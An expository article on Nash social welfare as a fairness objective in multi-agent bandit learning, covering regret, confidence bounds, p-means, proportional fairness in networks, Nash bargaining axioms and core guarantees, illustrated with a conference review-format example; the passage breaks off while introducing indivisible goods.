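# Nash social welfare under uncertainty: the product of utilities as a fairness objective and how algorithms learn to maximise it

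## Background: choosing for several agents before their payoffs are known

Nash social welfare is a rule for judging decisions that affect several people. It ranks outcomes by the product of the utilities those people receive. Economists and computer scientists often treat it as a compromise between maximising the total benefit and protecting whoever is worst off. The rule is fairly easy to apply when the decision-maker already knows what each option is worth to each person. When these values are unknown, the decision-maker has to learn them by trying the options, and every trial affects everyone.

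In *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Hossain, Micha and Shah (2020) mention a conference that must decide how to structure its review process, which affects several research communities. Suppose the conference is considering three formats: long reviews with a written reply from the authors, quick reviews by two referees, and a compromise between them. Theorists do best under long reviews because their proofs take months to check, while experimenters and system builders prefer quick ones because their results date quickly. Nobody knows beforehand how large these differences are, so the organisers run a format for a year and ask each community how it went.

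### Agents, arms and policies

An *agent* is a person or group whose utility counts in the decision, such as each of the three communities. The *learner* makes the choices, and here it is the conference. The options are called *arms*, a gambling term explained in the next part. The learner picks one arm in each round. N is the number of agents, K the number of arms and T the number of rounds.

*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for an agent. Hossain and colleagues let it run from 0 to 1. The upper limit only sets the units, but the choice of zero can change which option has the highest product of utilities. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) uses each agent's own weights to combine the several kinds of reward an arm yields at once, such as speed and accuracy for a review format, into that agent's utility.

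The reward an agent gets from an arm varies from round to round, because even a good format can have a bad year. What matters for planning is the average. Write μᵢₖ for the mean reward of agent i from arm k. All these averages together form the *mean reward matrix* μ, a table with one row per agent and one column per arm. For the conference it might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Long reviews | Quick reviews | Compromise |
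|---|---|---|---|
| Theorists | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Experimenters | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| System builders | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The learner does not have to commit to one column. It can choose a *policy* p, a probability distribution over the arms, and draw the arm of each round from it. If pₖ is the probability of arm k, the *expected utility* of agent i is

p₁μᵢ₁ + p₂μᵢ₂ + … + p_K μᵢ_K.

Under the policy p = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), theorists expect 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.52. The same sum for the other two rows also gives 0.52. (In any single year a community gets the result of the format drawn, not the average. Whether that matters for fairness is a question of its own.)

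Two familiar rules choose a policy based on the agents' utilities. The utilitarian rule picks the policy with the largest total utility. In the table, that is quick reviews every year, with a total of 1.7 against 1.3 and 1.6 for the other policies, although theorists then get only 0.2.

The egalitarian rule maximises the utility of the worst-off agent. No single format gets this minimum above 0.5, but the lottery (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) raises it to 0.52.

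### The bandit problem with one agent

With one agent, the table has a single row, and the remaining difficulty is that its entries are unknown. This is the *multi-armed bandit problem*, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces its study to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, with medical trials as the original application. T. L. Lai, in a review on the publisher's page for the textbook *Bandit Algorithms*, instead dates the problem to Herbert Robbins in 1952, and credits his own 1985 paper with Robbins for developing the theory through the concept of regret.

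In the basic version, each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the learner does not know. In every round, the learner picks an arm and sees only that arm's reward, a restriction called *bandit feedback*. The goal is a large total reward over T rounds. The learner must therefore balance *exploitation*, choosing the arm that looks best on the data so far, with *exploration*, choosing an arm to learn about it even if another currently looks better.

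A learner that only exploits can fail badly. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and both otherwise give 0. The learner tries each arm once, then always takes the one with the higher average. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, arm 1 gives 1 on its first trial and arm 2 gives 0. Arm 2's average is then 0 and arm 1's always stays above 0, so the learner never returns to arm 2, the better arm. Over a million rounds, this mistake reduces the expected reward by about 100,000.

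*Regret* is the standard measure of such losses. If aₜ is the arm of round t, and μ(a) the mean reward of arm a, then

regret = T × (mean reward of the best arm) − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

Regret compares the learner with someone who knew the best arm from the start and always chose it. The formula uses mean rewards rather than the rewards actually received, so regret increases when the learner picks a poor arm but not when a good arm happens to give a low reward. The choice of arms still depends on chance, so theorists usually bound the expected regret.

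### How quickly an average becomes reliable

How much exploration the learner needs depends on how far an observed average can stray from the true mean. A good answer comes from Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1994), a reprint of a paper of 1963. In words: when independent observations all lie within fixed limits, a large gap between their sum and its expected value is very unlikely, and the bound on its probability depends only on those limits, not on the shape of the distributions. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general formula for sums. For the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 with mean μ, it becomes

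P( |average − μ| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Fixing a tolerable probability of error δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), which shrinks like 1/√n. With δ = 0.05, the sample mean is within about 0.14 of the true mean after a hundred observations, and within about 0.014 after ten thousand.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that n is fixed in advance, but a bandit learner decides how often to pull an arm partly from the rewards that arm has given. For example, it might pull an arm a third time only if the first two pulls gave no reward. Slivkins handles this by imagining a tape for each arm with all its rewards written on it beforehand, so that the j-th pull reads the j-th cell. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the first j cells for every fixed j. If the bound holds for all j at once, it holds for however many pulls the learner makes.

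The margin must be wider to hold for every arm and every tape length at once. Slivkins uses a *confidence radius* of √(2 log T / n), where log is the natural logarithm. With this radius as ε, the error probability for one arm and one tape length is at most 2/T⁴. There are K arms and T possible lengths, so the chance that any of these averages differs from its true mean by more than its radius is at most K × T × 2/T⁴, which is below 2/T² if there are fewer arms than rounds. For T = 1,000,000 and n = 10,000, the radius is about 0.053, roughly four times the 0.014 above, which seems a modest increase for a guarantee that covers the whole run.

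### What "regret of order √T" means

The 1/√n rule explains the most common rate in this literature. Suppose two arms have means that differ by Δ. The learner needs about 1/Δ² pulls before the averages are accurate enough to tell the arms apart, and each pull of the worse arm loses Δ in expected reward. The total loss is therefore about 1/Δ, ignoring constants and logarithms. It also cannot exceed ΔT, the loss from pulling the worse arm in all T rounds.

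For T = 1,000,000 rounds, the learner detects a gap of 0.1 after about 100 pulls and loses about 10. It can't detect a gap of 0.0001 within the run, but it loses at most 100 by missing it. The worst case lies between these, at Δ = 1/√T = 0.001, where the learner needs all its rounds to detect the gap and can lose up to √T = 1,000.

So regret of order √T means a loss of about 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 a round. The total keeps growing with T, but the average loss goes to zero, as it does for any regret that grows more slowly than T. Slivkins proves a guarantee of this order for learners that adapt their exploration to the rewards they have seen. For simpler learners, which fix the amount of exploration beforehand, the guarantee is of order T^(2/3):

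| Rounds T | √T | Loss per round | T^(2/3) | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 22 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 464 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

Slivkins shows that for every algorithm there is some set of K arms on which the expected regret is at least of order √(KT). If the arms stay fixed while T grows, regret can be of order log T, but the constant factor depends on the gaps between the arms' mean rewards and can be arbitrarily large.

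Papers on bandits usually write these rates with the symbol Õ, which hides constants and logarithmic factors. For example, one algorithm in Slivkins's book has regret of order √(KT log T), which is written as Õ(√(KT)). The hidden factors are not always negligible. At a million rounds √(log T) is about 3.7, so a regret given as 1,000 could easily be several thousand. The rates are also not very informative when T is small. A yearly conference has twenty rounds in twenty years, so the average regret is √20 / 20, or about 0.22 per round, before any constants. That is as large as many of the differences in the table above. The theory fits better when there are many rounds, as on a news site where each visitor counts as a round.

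### What changes with several agents

With several agents, there may be no arm that is best for everyone. In the conference table, long reviews are best for theorists and quick reviews are best for the other two. One way to define a best arm is to treat the agents' total reward as the reward of a single agent. Under any policy, this total is a weighted average of the arms' totals, so some single arm achieves the maximum and the one-agent algorithms apply unchanged.

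Hossain and colleagues reject this shortcut with an example of ten agents and two arms. Four agents get 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, and the other six get the reverse. A learner that maximises the total utility eventually pulls only the second arm, so four agents get nothing. Maximising the minimum utility splits the rounds evenly, which ignores that one group is larger. They think a proportional split is right, with the first arm pulled in 40% of the rounds and the second in 60%, and this split maximises the product of the utilities. The learner's goal is therefore to find a fair policy rather than a best arm.

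In each round, the learner chooses a policy and draws an arm from it, and every agent receives its own random reward from that arm. The learner sees all N rewards, so each pull gives one observation for every entry in a column of the table. Extra agents therefore make the table less difficult to estimate than their number suggests. The learner has N × K means to estimate but only K arms to try. The confidence radius that Hossain and colleagues use contains log(NKt), where t is the current round, while the one-agent version contains log T. With ten agents, three arms and a million rounds, the logarithm rises from 13.8 to 17.2 and the radius by about 12%.

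Learning is harder with several agents because an unpopular arm may still belong in the fair policy, whereas a learner serving one agent can drop an arm for good once the data show that another is better. Long reviews have the lowest total in the conference table, and two of the three communities rank them last, yet the lottery that guarantees everyone 0.52 uses them a fifth of the time. The learner therefore needs a rough estimate of each arm's value to each agent, and small errors anywhere in the table can shift the policy it chooses.

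Fairness in this setting means fairness to the agents. Other work on fair bandits protects the arms, for example by requiring the learner to pull each arm in some minimum share of the rounds. That makes sense if the arms are job applicants, but review formats have no interests to protect.

Even when the whole table is known, people can disagree about which policy is fair. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, use the same model but object to judging policies by utilities alone. They would give each of the N agents control of an equal share of the probability, 1/N, to assign only to that agent's favourite arms. For Hossain's ten agents this again gives 40% and 60%. For the conference it gives long reviews a third of the time, quick reviews two thirds, and the compromise never, because it is nobody's first choice. Theorists then expect 0.43, experimenters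 0.63 and system builders 0.50, so theorists and system builders do worse than under the lottery that gives everyone 0.52. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses in exchange for an equal say.

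## The product of utilities and why it favours balanced outcomes

The product rule judges a policy by the expected utilities it gives the agents, which is the approach that Caiata and colleagues object to. Write uᵢ for the expected utility of agent i under a policy p. The *Nash product* of the policy is

u₁ × u₂ × … × u_N,

and the rule picks the policy with the largest product. The name comes from John Nash, who used such a product to settle bargains between two people.

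In the conference example, long reviews score 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.027, quick reviews 0.112 and the compromise 0.150. The lottery that does best for the worst-off community gives every community 0.52, so it scores 0.52³ = 0.141. Using the compromise every year scores higher than this lottery, although it leaves two of the three communities slightly worse off than under the lottery.

### Three forms of one ranking

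The *Nash geometric mean* is the N-th root of the product, (u₁ × … × u_N)^(1/N). A third form is the sum of logarithms, log u₁ + … + log u_N, which equals the logarithm of the product. Roots and logarithms both rise whenever the number inside them rises, so all three forms put fixed outcomes in the same order:

| | Nash product | Nash geometric mean | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise every year | 0.150 | 0.531 | −1.90 |
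| Lottery giving everyone 0.52 | 0.141 | 0.520 | −1.96 |

The geometric mean is the easiest to interpret because it stays on the scale of the utilities. If everyone gets 0.52, it is 0.52. The product shrinks as agents join, so that ten agents with 0.5 each have a product below 0.001. The sum of logarithms is easier to compute with because it is a concave function of the policy, meaning that its graph has no separate peaks where a search could get stuck. Hossain and colleagues note that a computer can therefore find the best policy in polynomial time once the table μ is known.

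The forms rank outcomes in the same order but give different distances between them, which matters when measuring a learner's losses. If one agent gets 0, the product is 0 and the logarithm is minus infinity however well the others do, so all such outcomes tie for last place.

### Equal percentage gains count equally

Suppose two agents share a total utility of 10. The product of their utilities is 25 for the split (5, 5) and 9 for (9, 1). Moving one unit from the richer agent to the poorer one turns (9, 1) into (8, 2) and raises the product to 16, because the poorer agent's utility doubles while the richer agent's falls by only a ninth.

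If agent i gains a small amount d, the sum of logarithms rises by about d/uᵢ, so the rule gives that gain the weight 1/uᵢ. At (8, 2) the weights are 1/8 and 1/2, so a small gain counts four times as much when it goes to the second agent. A 1% gain in utility adds the same amount to the sum whichever agent receives it.

For larger changes, one has to multiply factors instead of adding percentages. A 25% gain exactly offsets a 20% loss, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

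The product can still favour a less equal outcome if one agent's proportional gain is large enough to offset the other's proportional loss. For example, (4, 7) scores 28 and beats (5, 5), which scores 25. The first agent loses 20% and the second gains 40%, so the product changes by a factor of 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12. If the first agent's utility were only 1, the second would need more than 25 to beat (5, 5). No gain to the second agent can make up for a utility of 0 for the first, because the product is then 0.

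### Ten agents and two arms

An example with ten agents from Hossain and colleagues shows how this weighting leads to proportional shares. Four agents get a reward of 1 only from the first arm, and the other six get it only from the second. If the learner pulls the first arm with probability p₁, each of the four expects a reward of p₁ and each of the six expects 1 − p₁.

The total utility is 4p₁ + 6(1 − p₁) = 6 − 2p₁, which is largest at p₁ = 0. The minimum is the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₁, which is largest at p₁ = 0.5. The Nash product is

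p₁⁴ (1 − p₁)⁶.

Its logarithm is 4 log p₁ + 6 log(1 − p₁), with slope 4/p₁ − 6/(1 − p₁). Setting the slope to zero gives 4(1 − p₁) = 6p₁, so p₁ = 0.4.

| Rule maximises | p₁ | Each of the four | Each of the six | Total | Worst-off agent | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 0.510 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |

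In this example, the product rule's outcome is much closer to the minimum rule's than to the sum rule's. Maximising the sum yields a total of 6 units, maximising the product yields 5.2, and maximising the minimum yields 5. The product and minimum rules differ more when the groups are less equal in size. With 99 agents on one side and one on the other, the minimum rule still splits the rounds evenly, while the product rule gives the single agent 1% of them.

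Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, works out the general case for n people who share a radio. Each person likes exactly one of five stations, and station k has n_k fans. The product of their utilities is largest when station k plays for a fraction n_k/n of the time. The result is the same as if each person controlled the radio for an equal share of the day.

Moulin does not think this is always right. If the stations carried news from five different home towns, listening would meet a need everybody has equally, and equal time for each station would make more sense. He also imagines a rescuer who can reach only one of several sinking boats. With boats of four and six people, maximising the product would mean going to the smaller boat with probability 0.4, which saves 5.2 people on average instead of six. Moulin expects nobody would hesitate to go to the fuller boat. The numbers are the same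 as in the bandit example, so the case for a split of 40% and 60% must depend partly on what the utilities represent.

### What balance costs in total utility

Balancing utilities sometimes reduces their total only slightly. In *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*, Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen (2022) consider a population in which 51 agents favour one arm and 49 favour another. Always pulling the majority's arm gives a total utility of 51. The product rule gives 51 × 0.51 + 49 × 0.49 = 50.02, which is about 2% lower, but every agent gets some utility.

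*Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) shows that maximising the product loses at most 6.7% of total utility when two agents could each reach the same maximum on their own, improving on a 2011 bound of 8.6%. A pair of arms can reach this limit. Suppose the first arm gives the agents utilities of 0 and 1, and the second gives them 1 and 0.27. Maximising the sum means always choosing the second arm, for a total of 1.27. Maximising the product means choosing it about 68% of the time, which gives the agents expected utilities of 0.68 and 0.50, a total of about 1.18.

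With many options, the loss can be much larger. Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020) show in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice* that when a budget or probability is divided among K options, the product rule always keeps at least a constant multiple of 1/√K of the largest possible total utility. This guarantee weakens as options are added. Moulin's radio example shows how such losses arise. Suppose one station has ten fans and a hundred other stations have one fan each. Maximising the sum means playing the popular station all day, for a total of 10. Maximising the product means playing it for only 10/110 of the day, which reduces the total to about 1.8.

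That is a loss of 82%, but maximising the sum gives 10 by playing nothing that 100 of the 110 listeners like.

### Between the average and the minimum

For any utilities that are not negative,

minimum ≤ geometric mean ≤ average.

The first inequality holds because every factor in the product is at least as large as the smallest one. The second is the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. Both become equalities only when all agents get the same utility. Jones and colleagues use these inequalities, with each term raised to the power N, to explain why the product is a compromise between the minimum and the average. Under the product policy for the ten agents, the minimum is 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.510 and the arithmetic mean is 0.52.

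The inequality compares three scores for one outcome, so it doesn't show that the policy maximising the middle score lies between the other two policies. It does imply a weaker result. If the egalitarian policy gives every agent the same utility e, the product policy's total utility is at least as high as the egalitarian total. This is because the product policy maximises the geometric mean, so its geometric mean is at least e, and its average utility is at least its geometric mean.

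The three scores belong to one family, the *p-means*. The letter p usually stands for the exponent, but since p is already the policy, call the exponent r:

M_r(u) = [ (u₁^r + … + u_N^r) / N ]^(1/r).

M_r is the average at r = 1. As r falls towards minus infinity, the smallest utility dominates the sum and M_r approaches the minimum. The formula is undefined at r = 0, but M_r tends to the geometric mean as r approaches 0. For r close to 0, u^r is approximately 1 + r log u, so the bracket is about 1 + rL, where L is the average of the logarithms. (1 + rL)^(1/r) then tends to e^L, which is the geometric mean.

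With exponent r, a small gain to agent i has a weight proportional to uᵢ^(r−1). An agent with half the utility of another therefore counts equally at r = 1, twice as much at r = 0 and four times as much at r = −1. In the ten-agent example this changes the best policy smoothly:

| Exponent r | Probability of the first arm | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 5.38 |
| 0 (product) | 0.40 | 5.20 |
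| −1 | 0.45 | 5.10 |
| −9 | 0.49 | 5.02 |
| towards −∞ | 0.50 | 5 |

Economists usually restrict the family to r ≤ 1 because of the *Pigou–Dalton transfer principle*. The principle requires that welfare not fall when a better-off agent loses some utility and a worse-off agent gains the same amount, so that the gap between them shrinks. Such a transfer raises welfare for r below 1 and leaves it unchanged at r = 1. The principle fails at r = 2. The squares of (5, 5) add up to 50 and those of (10, 0) add up to 100, so maximising welfare would give everything to one agent.

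The transfer principle allows any exponent r below 1. In *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025) accordingly treat the exponent as a choice between total benefit and fairness, in a setting where each round serves a different user. Choosing r = 0, which corresponds to the product, requires a further reason. One possible reason is that, in the table, only the product matches each arm's probability to the size of its group.

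### Proportional fairness in communication networks

Network engineers use the same rule under the name *proportional fairness*. Their agents are data flows that share links of limited capacity, and an outcome is a list of transmission rates. Princeton University's *TCP Congestion Control*, a set of lecture notes, gives a definition that does not mention a product. Leaving out the weights it allows for different users, rates x are proportionally fair if every other feasible list of rates x′ satisfies

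(x′₁ − x₁)/x₁ + … + (x′_N − x_N)/x_N ≤ 0.

So no change can produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses.

Moving a small fraction ε of the way from x to x′ changes the sum of logarithms by about ε times the left-hand side. If x maximises the product, no such step can increase this sum, so the left-hand side cannot be positive. Conversely, a logarithm never lies above its tangent line, so if the left-hand side is zero or negative, x′ cannot have a larger product than x.

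The first half of the argument needs the intermediate points to be feasible. They always are for a learner that can choose its arm at random, because it can follow one policy with probability 1 − ε and another with probability ε. Without randomisation, there may be no proportionally fair choice. Among the three conference formats, the compromise has the highest product, but moving from it to quick reviews lowers theorists' utility by 60% and raises experimenters' by 60% and system builders' by 17%. These changes add up to a gain, so the compromise is not proportionally fair.

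If the conference may use a lottery, the product is largest when the lottery picks quick reviews 22% of the time and the compromise 78%. Expected utility is then 0.43 for theorists, 0.57 for experimenters and 0.62 for system builders. Switching to long reviews would raise the theorists' utility by 107% but cut the experimenters' by 47% and the system builders' by 84%. These changes sum to −24%, so the product-maximising lottery never uses long reviews, although the egalitarian lottery uses them a fifth of the time.

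A small network shows why engineers might want to maximise the product of the flows' rates. Two links can each carry one unit of traffic. One long flow needs both links, and two short flows need one link each. Maximising total traffic shuts out the long flow and gives each short flow 1. Equal rates give each flow 1/2, for a total of 1.5. If the long flow has rate x, the product is x(1 − x)², which is largest at x = 1/3. The short flows then get 2/3 each, and the total is 1.67. The long flow gets less than the others because it uses twice as much capacity per unit of traffic.

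*Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) showed that a network can reach such a solution through simple rules for adjusting the rates. Its algorithms generalise a familiar scheme in which a sender raises its rate in steady steps while the network is clear and cuts it by a fraction when there is congestion. The paper proved that the rates are stable around a proportionally fair optimum. In one version, each link has a price that reflects how scarce its capacity is. A sender that maximises log x minus x times the total price along its route will choose x = 1/(total price). In the small network, a price of 1.5 per link leads the long flow to send 1/3 and the short flows 2/3, which fills both links.

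The Princeton notes describe a version of the p-means for networks, with a parameter α equal to 1 − r, where r is the exponent of the p-mean. Setting α to 1 gives proportional fairness, 2 gives the harmonic mean, and infinity gives the largest possible minimum. TCP Vegas, a widely studied protocol, behaves as if its senders had logarithmic utilities.

### How much the others give up for one agent

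The weight 1/uᵢ has no upper limit, which raises a worry about an agent who can gain very little from anything. Suppose nine agents get 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second. A tenth gets 0 from the first and only 0.1 from the second. The product is

p₁⁹ × 0.1(1 − p₁).

The factor 0.1 multiplies the score of every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The maximum is at p₁ = 0.9, as it would be if the tenth agent could get 1. Compared with always pulling the first arm, the other nine agents lose 0.9 in total and the tenth gains 0.01. A utilitarian would object that the nine lose ninety units of utility for every unit the tenth gains.

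The egalitarian rule goes much further. It sets p₁ = 0.1(1 − p₁), so p₁ = 1/11 and everyone has a utility of about 0.09. Moulin shows that, in general, when fans enjoy their stations with different intensities, the egalitarian rule gives each station time in inverse proportion to the intensity of its least enthusiastic fan.

Proportional fairness limits how much the other agents sacrifice for any one agent under the product rule. If the product policy were replaced by the one the others would choose if agent i did not exist, agent i could lose at most 100% of its utility. Since all the percentage changes must add up to zero or less, the others' percentage gains add up to at most 100. In the example, each of the nine would go from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 11.1%, and nine such gains reach the limit exactly. Among a thousand agents, ignoring one would bring the others an average gain of at most about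 0.1%. With only two agents, ignoring one could bring the other a gain of up to 100%, so the product rule may leave an agent with half of what it could otherwise get.

Whether the tenth agent should have a tenth of the rounds depends on why the 0.1 is so low. If it reflects a taste, Moulin considers it a considerable advantage that the intensity of the taste doesn't affect the result. People can gain by exaggerating their enthusiasm when the arbitrator maximises the sum, and by understating it when the arbitrator maximises the minimum, but neither has any effect under the product. If the 0.1 reflects a disability, a tenth of the rounds may be too little. In *Fair Distribution*, Moulin describes a compensation principle under which people who turn resources into welfare less effectively should receive more of them. If the numbers are years of life gained from a treatment, the ninety-to-one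 exchange seems very hard to defend.

Some agents are hard to satisfy only because few arms suit them. In another of Moulin's radio examples, two listeners each like a single station that no one else likes. Three other listeners share three more stations, each liked by two of them. Maximising the sum of utilities gives the first two listeners nothing. The egalitarian rule lets everyone hear a station they like for 2/7 of the day, so the three flexible listeners get no benefit from being easy to please. Maximising the product divides the day equally among the five stations, which gives the first two listeners 0.2 of the day each and the flexible ones 0.4.

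Maximising the product can also leave an agent worse off than equalising utilities would. Moulin describes two people who each divide 20 hours between growing corn and leisure, and whose utility is the smaller of their corn and their leisure. When they are equally productive, both get 10. If the first becomes twice as productive, the efficient outcomes satisfy 3u₁ + 2u₂ = 60. The egalitarian outcome is then (12, 12), but maximising the product gives (10, 15). The more productive person gives up more corn for each hour of leisure, so raising that person's utility by 1 lowers the other's by 1.5, and the other person receives the entire gain.

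Finally, an agent may have little to gain because it does fairly well whatever happens. Suppose one agent gets 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, while another gets 0.50 and 0.51. The second agent can improve by only 2%, and the product rule always pulls the first arm. If the second agent's utility were measured from 0.50 instead of from zero, its utilities would be 0 and 0.01, and the rule would pull each arm half the time.

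## What justifies the product rule, and its dependence on the zero point

Every rule between the sum and the minimum favours balance to some degree. Among the p-means, only the product needs no common unit for different people's utilities. It does need a zero point for each person, the outcome at which that person's utility is zero. Both features go back to John Nash's theory of bargaining.

### Nash's bargaining argument

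In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much two people who can cooperate in several ways should each expect to gain. He measured utility by choices between lotteries. If someone is indifferent between outcome B and a coin toss between outcomes A and C, the utility of B is halfway between those of A and C. Such choices don't determine the zero or the unit of utility, because if u describes a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. Nash set the zero at the outcome in which the two people don't cooperate and left each person's unit free.

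Let S be the set of utility pairs that the two can reach. Because they may use lotteries, S contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Nash placed three conditions on the solution:

- *Efficiency*: no other pair in S is better for both people.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if the solution of a larger set T lies in a smaller set S within it, it is also the solution of S.
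- *Symmetry*: if S looks the same when the two people swap places, both get the same utility.

Nash built the freedom to change units into his definition of utility, so it is not on the list. Later papers, such as *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025), state it as a separate axiom called *scale invariance*.

Only the pair with the largest product meets these conditions. If we choose units so that this pair becomes (1, 1), no pair in S can have a sum above 2, because a short step from (1, 1) towards such a pair would raise the product above 1. So S fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. By efficiency and symmetry, the solution of the square is (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is also in S, it is the solution of S by independence.

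In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money. The product of their utility gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, they would gain 14 and 4, which would raise the total from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56.

Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten does not change his preferences. The product for every bargain rises tenfold, so the best bargain stays the same. Maximising the sum, however, would now give Jack every object except possibly the pen, which both men would value at 10.

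Scale invariance also matters for measures built on social welfare, such as the price of anarchy, which compares the welfare reached when players pursue their own payoffs with the best achievable welfare. In an example from *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), rescaling one player's utility changes the price of anarchy if welfare is the sum of utilities but not if it is the product.

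### From a bargain to a ranking

Nash's theorem selects one outcome for two people. A learner has to rank policies for N agents who may never negotiate. Kaneko and Nakamura (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, derived such a ranking. In place of a failed negotiation they used an *origin*, a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, and measured utilities from there. They imposed four conditions:

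- *Pareto*: if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality*: society's ranking of two options depends only on people's preferences over lotteries between those options and the origin, whatever the options are.
- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter which person has which preferences.
- *Continuity*: tiny changes in utility don't cause sudden reversals in the ranking.

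The second condition implies scale invariance, since changing the unit of utility does not change preferences over lotteries. Scale invariance and neutrality together imply that only the ratio between each person's utilities from the two options can matter.

An argument with two agents shows how this leads to the product. Suppose society ranked (4, 1) above (2, 2). Halving the first agent's utilities and doubling the second's preserves the ratio between each agent's utilities in the two options, so society must also rank (2, 2) above (1, 4). It would then rank (4, 1) above (1, 4), which contradicts anonymity. The reverse ranking fails in the same way, so (4, 1) and (2, 2), which both have product 4, must tie.

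By the same steps, any pair (a, b) ties with the pair in which both agents get √(ab). With more agents, we can apply this to two agents at a time until everyone has the geometric mean of the original utilities. The Pareto condition then ranks a higher geometric mean above a lower one. When all utilities are positive, the argument doesn't use continuity.

### What the best policy guarantees

Some people will find these axioms too abstract to settle what is fair, but the product rule also has consequences that they can judge directly. Let p* be the policy with the largest product, and suppose that each agent gets a positive mean reward from at least one arm. Then p* gives everyone positive utility, because choosing all arms equally often already makes the product positive.

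Because the learner can randomise, p* is proportionally fair: if it switched to any other policy q, the agents' percentage gains and losses would add up to zero or less. Agent i's change is uᵢ(q)/uᵢ(p*) − 1, and there are N agents, so

u₁(q)/u₁(p*) + … + u_N(q)/u_N(p*) ≤ N.

This inequality is the first-order condition for the best policy. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) prove it for all concave utilities, including non-differentiable ones.

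No ratio in the sum is negative, so no single ratio can exceed N. Let q be the policy that always pulls agent i's favourite arm. It follows that

uᵢ(p*) ≥ (1/N) × (the most that agent i could get).

In the conference example, theorists could get at most 0.9, so the rule guarantees them 0.3, and they get 0.43. The guarantee is tight when one agent disagrees completely with 99 others, because that agent gets exactly 1% of the rounds.

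Groups have a similar guarantee. Suppose a group G of |G| agents could leave with its proportional share of the probability, |G|/N, and use it on any policy q, while the remaining probability gave its members zero utility. A policy is in the *core* if no group could leave this way and make at least one member better off and none worse off.

*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) gives a short proof that p* is in the core. If some group G could gain by leaving, there would be a q for which uᵢ(q)/uᵢ(p*) is at least N/|G| for every member and larger for at least one. The members' ratios would then add up to more than |G| × N/|G| = N, which the first-order condition rules out.

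The core condition is the 1/N guarantee when applied to a single agent, and Pareto efficiency (nobody can gain unless someone else loses) when applied to all agents together. In the example with ten agents and two arms, applying it to the groups in between rules out every split except 40% and 60%. An equal split fails because it gives the six agents 0.5 each, when they could get 0.6 each with their own share.

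A learner only approximates p*, and its policy can come close to the largest product while falling far short of these guarantees. The largest product for the ten agents is about 0.0012, so a policy that gives four of them nothing, and therefore has a product of zero, falls short of the maximum by only 0.0012. Hossain and colleagues leave open whether their bounds on lost product also limit violations of other fairness guarantees.

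Scale invariance makes exaggeration pointless, but an agent can still gain by misreporting which arms it likes. Suppose four listeners share a radio. The first likes stations A and C, the second A and D, the third B, C and D, and the fourth only B. The product rule plays A and B for half the day each, so everyone hears a station they like half the time. If the third listener denies liking B, the rule plays each station for a quarter of the day. The third listener then hears a station they like for three quarters of the day, and the fourth for only one quarter.

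Aziz and colleagues prove that no such lie can more than double an agent's utility, whereas under the egalitarian rule the largest possible gain grows in proportion to the number of options. In their simulations, some agent could gain by lying under the product rule in almost every case, but never by much. An earlier theorem shows that no rule can be efficient, give every agent something and prevent all gains from lying, so a factor of 2 seems a fairly good result.

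### Indivisible goods

A learner can divide probability in any proportion, but a painting has to go to one person. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) studies such indivisible goods when a person's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the goods in it. An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. This is impossible when the only good is a painting that two people want. A weaker condition, *envy-free up to one good*, requires that if one person envies another, removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy.

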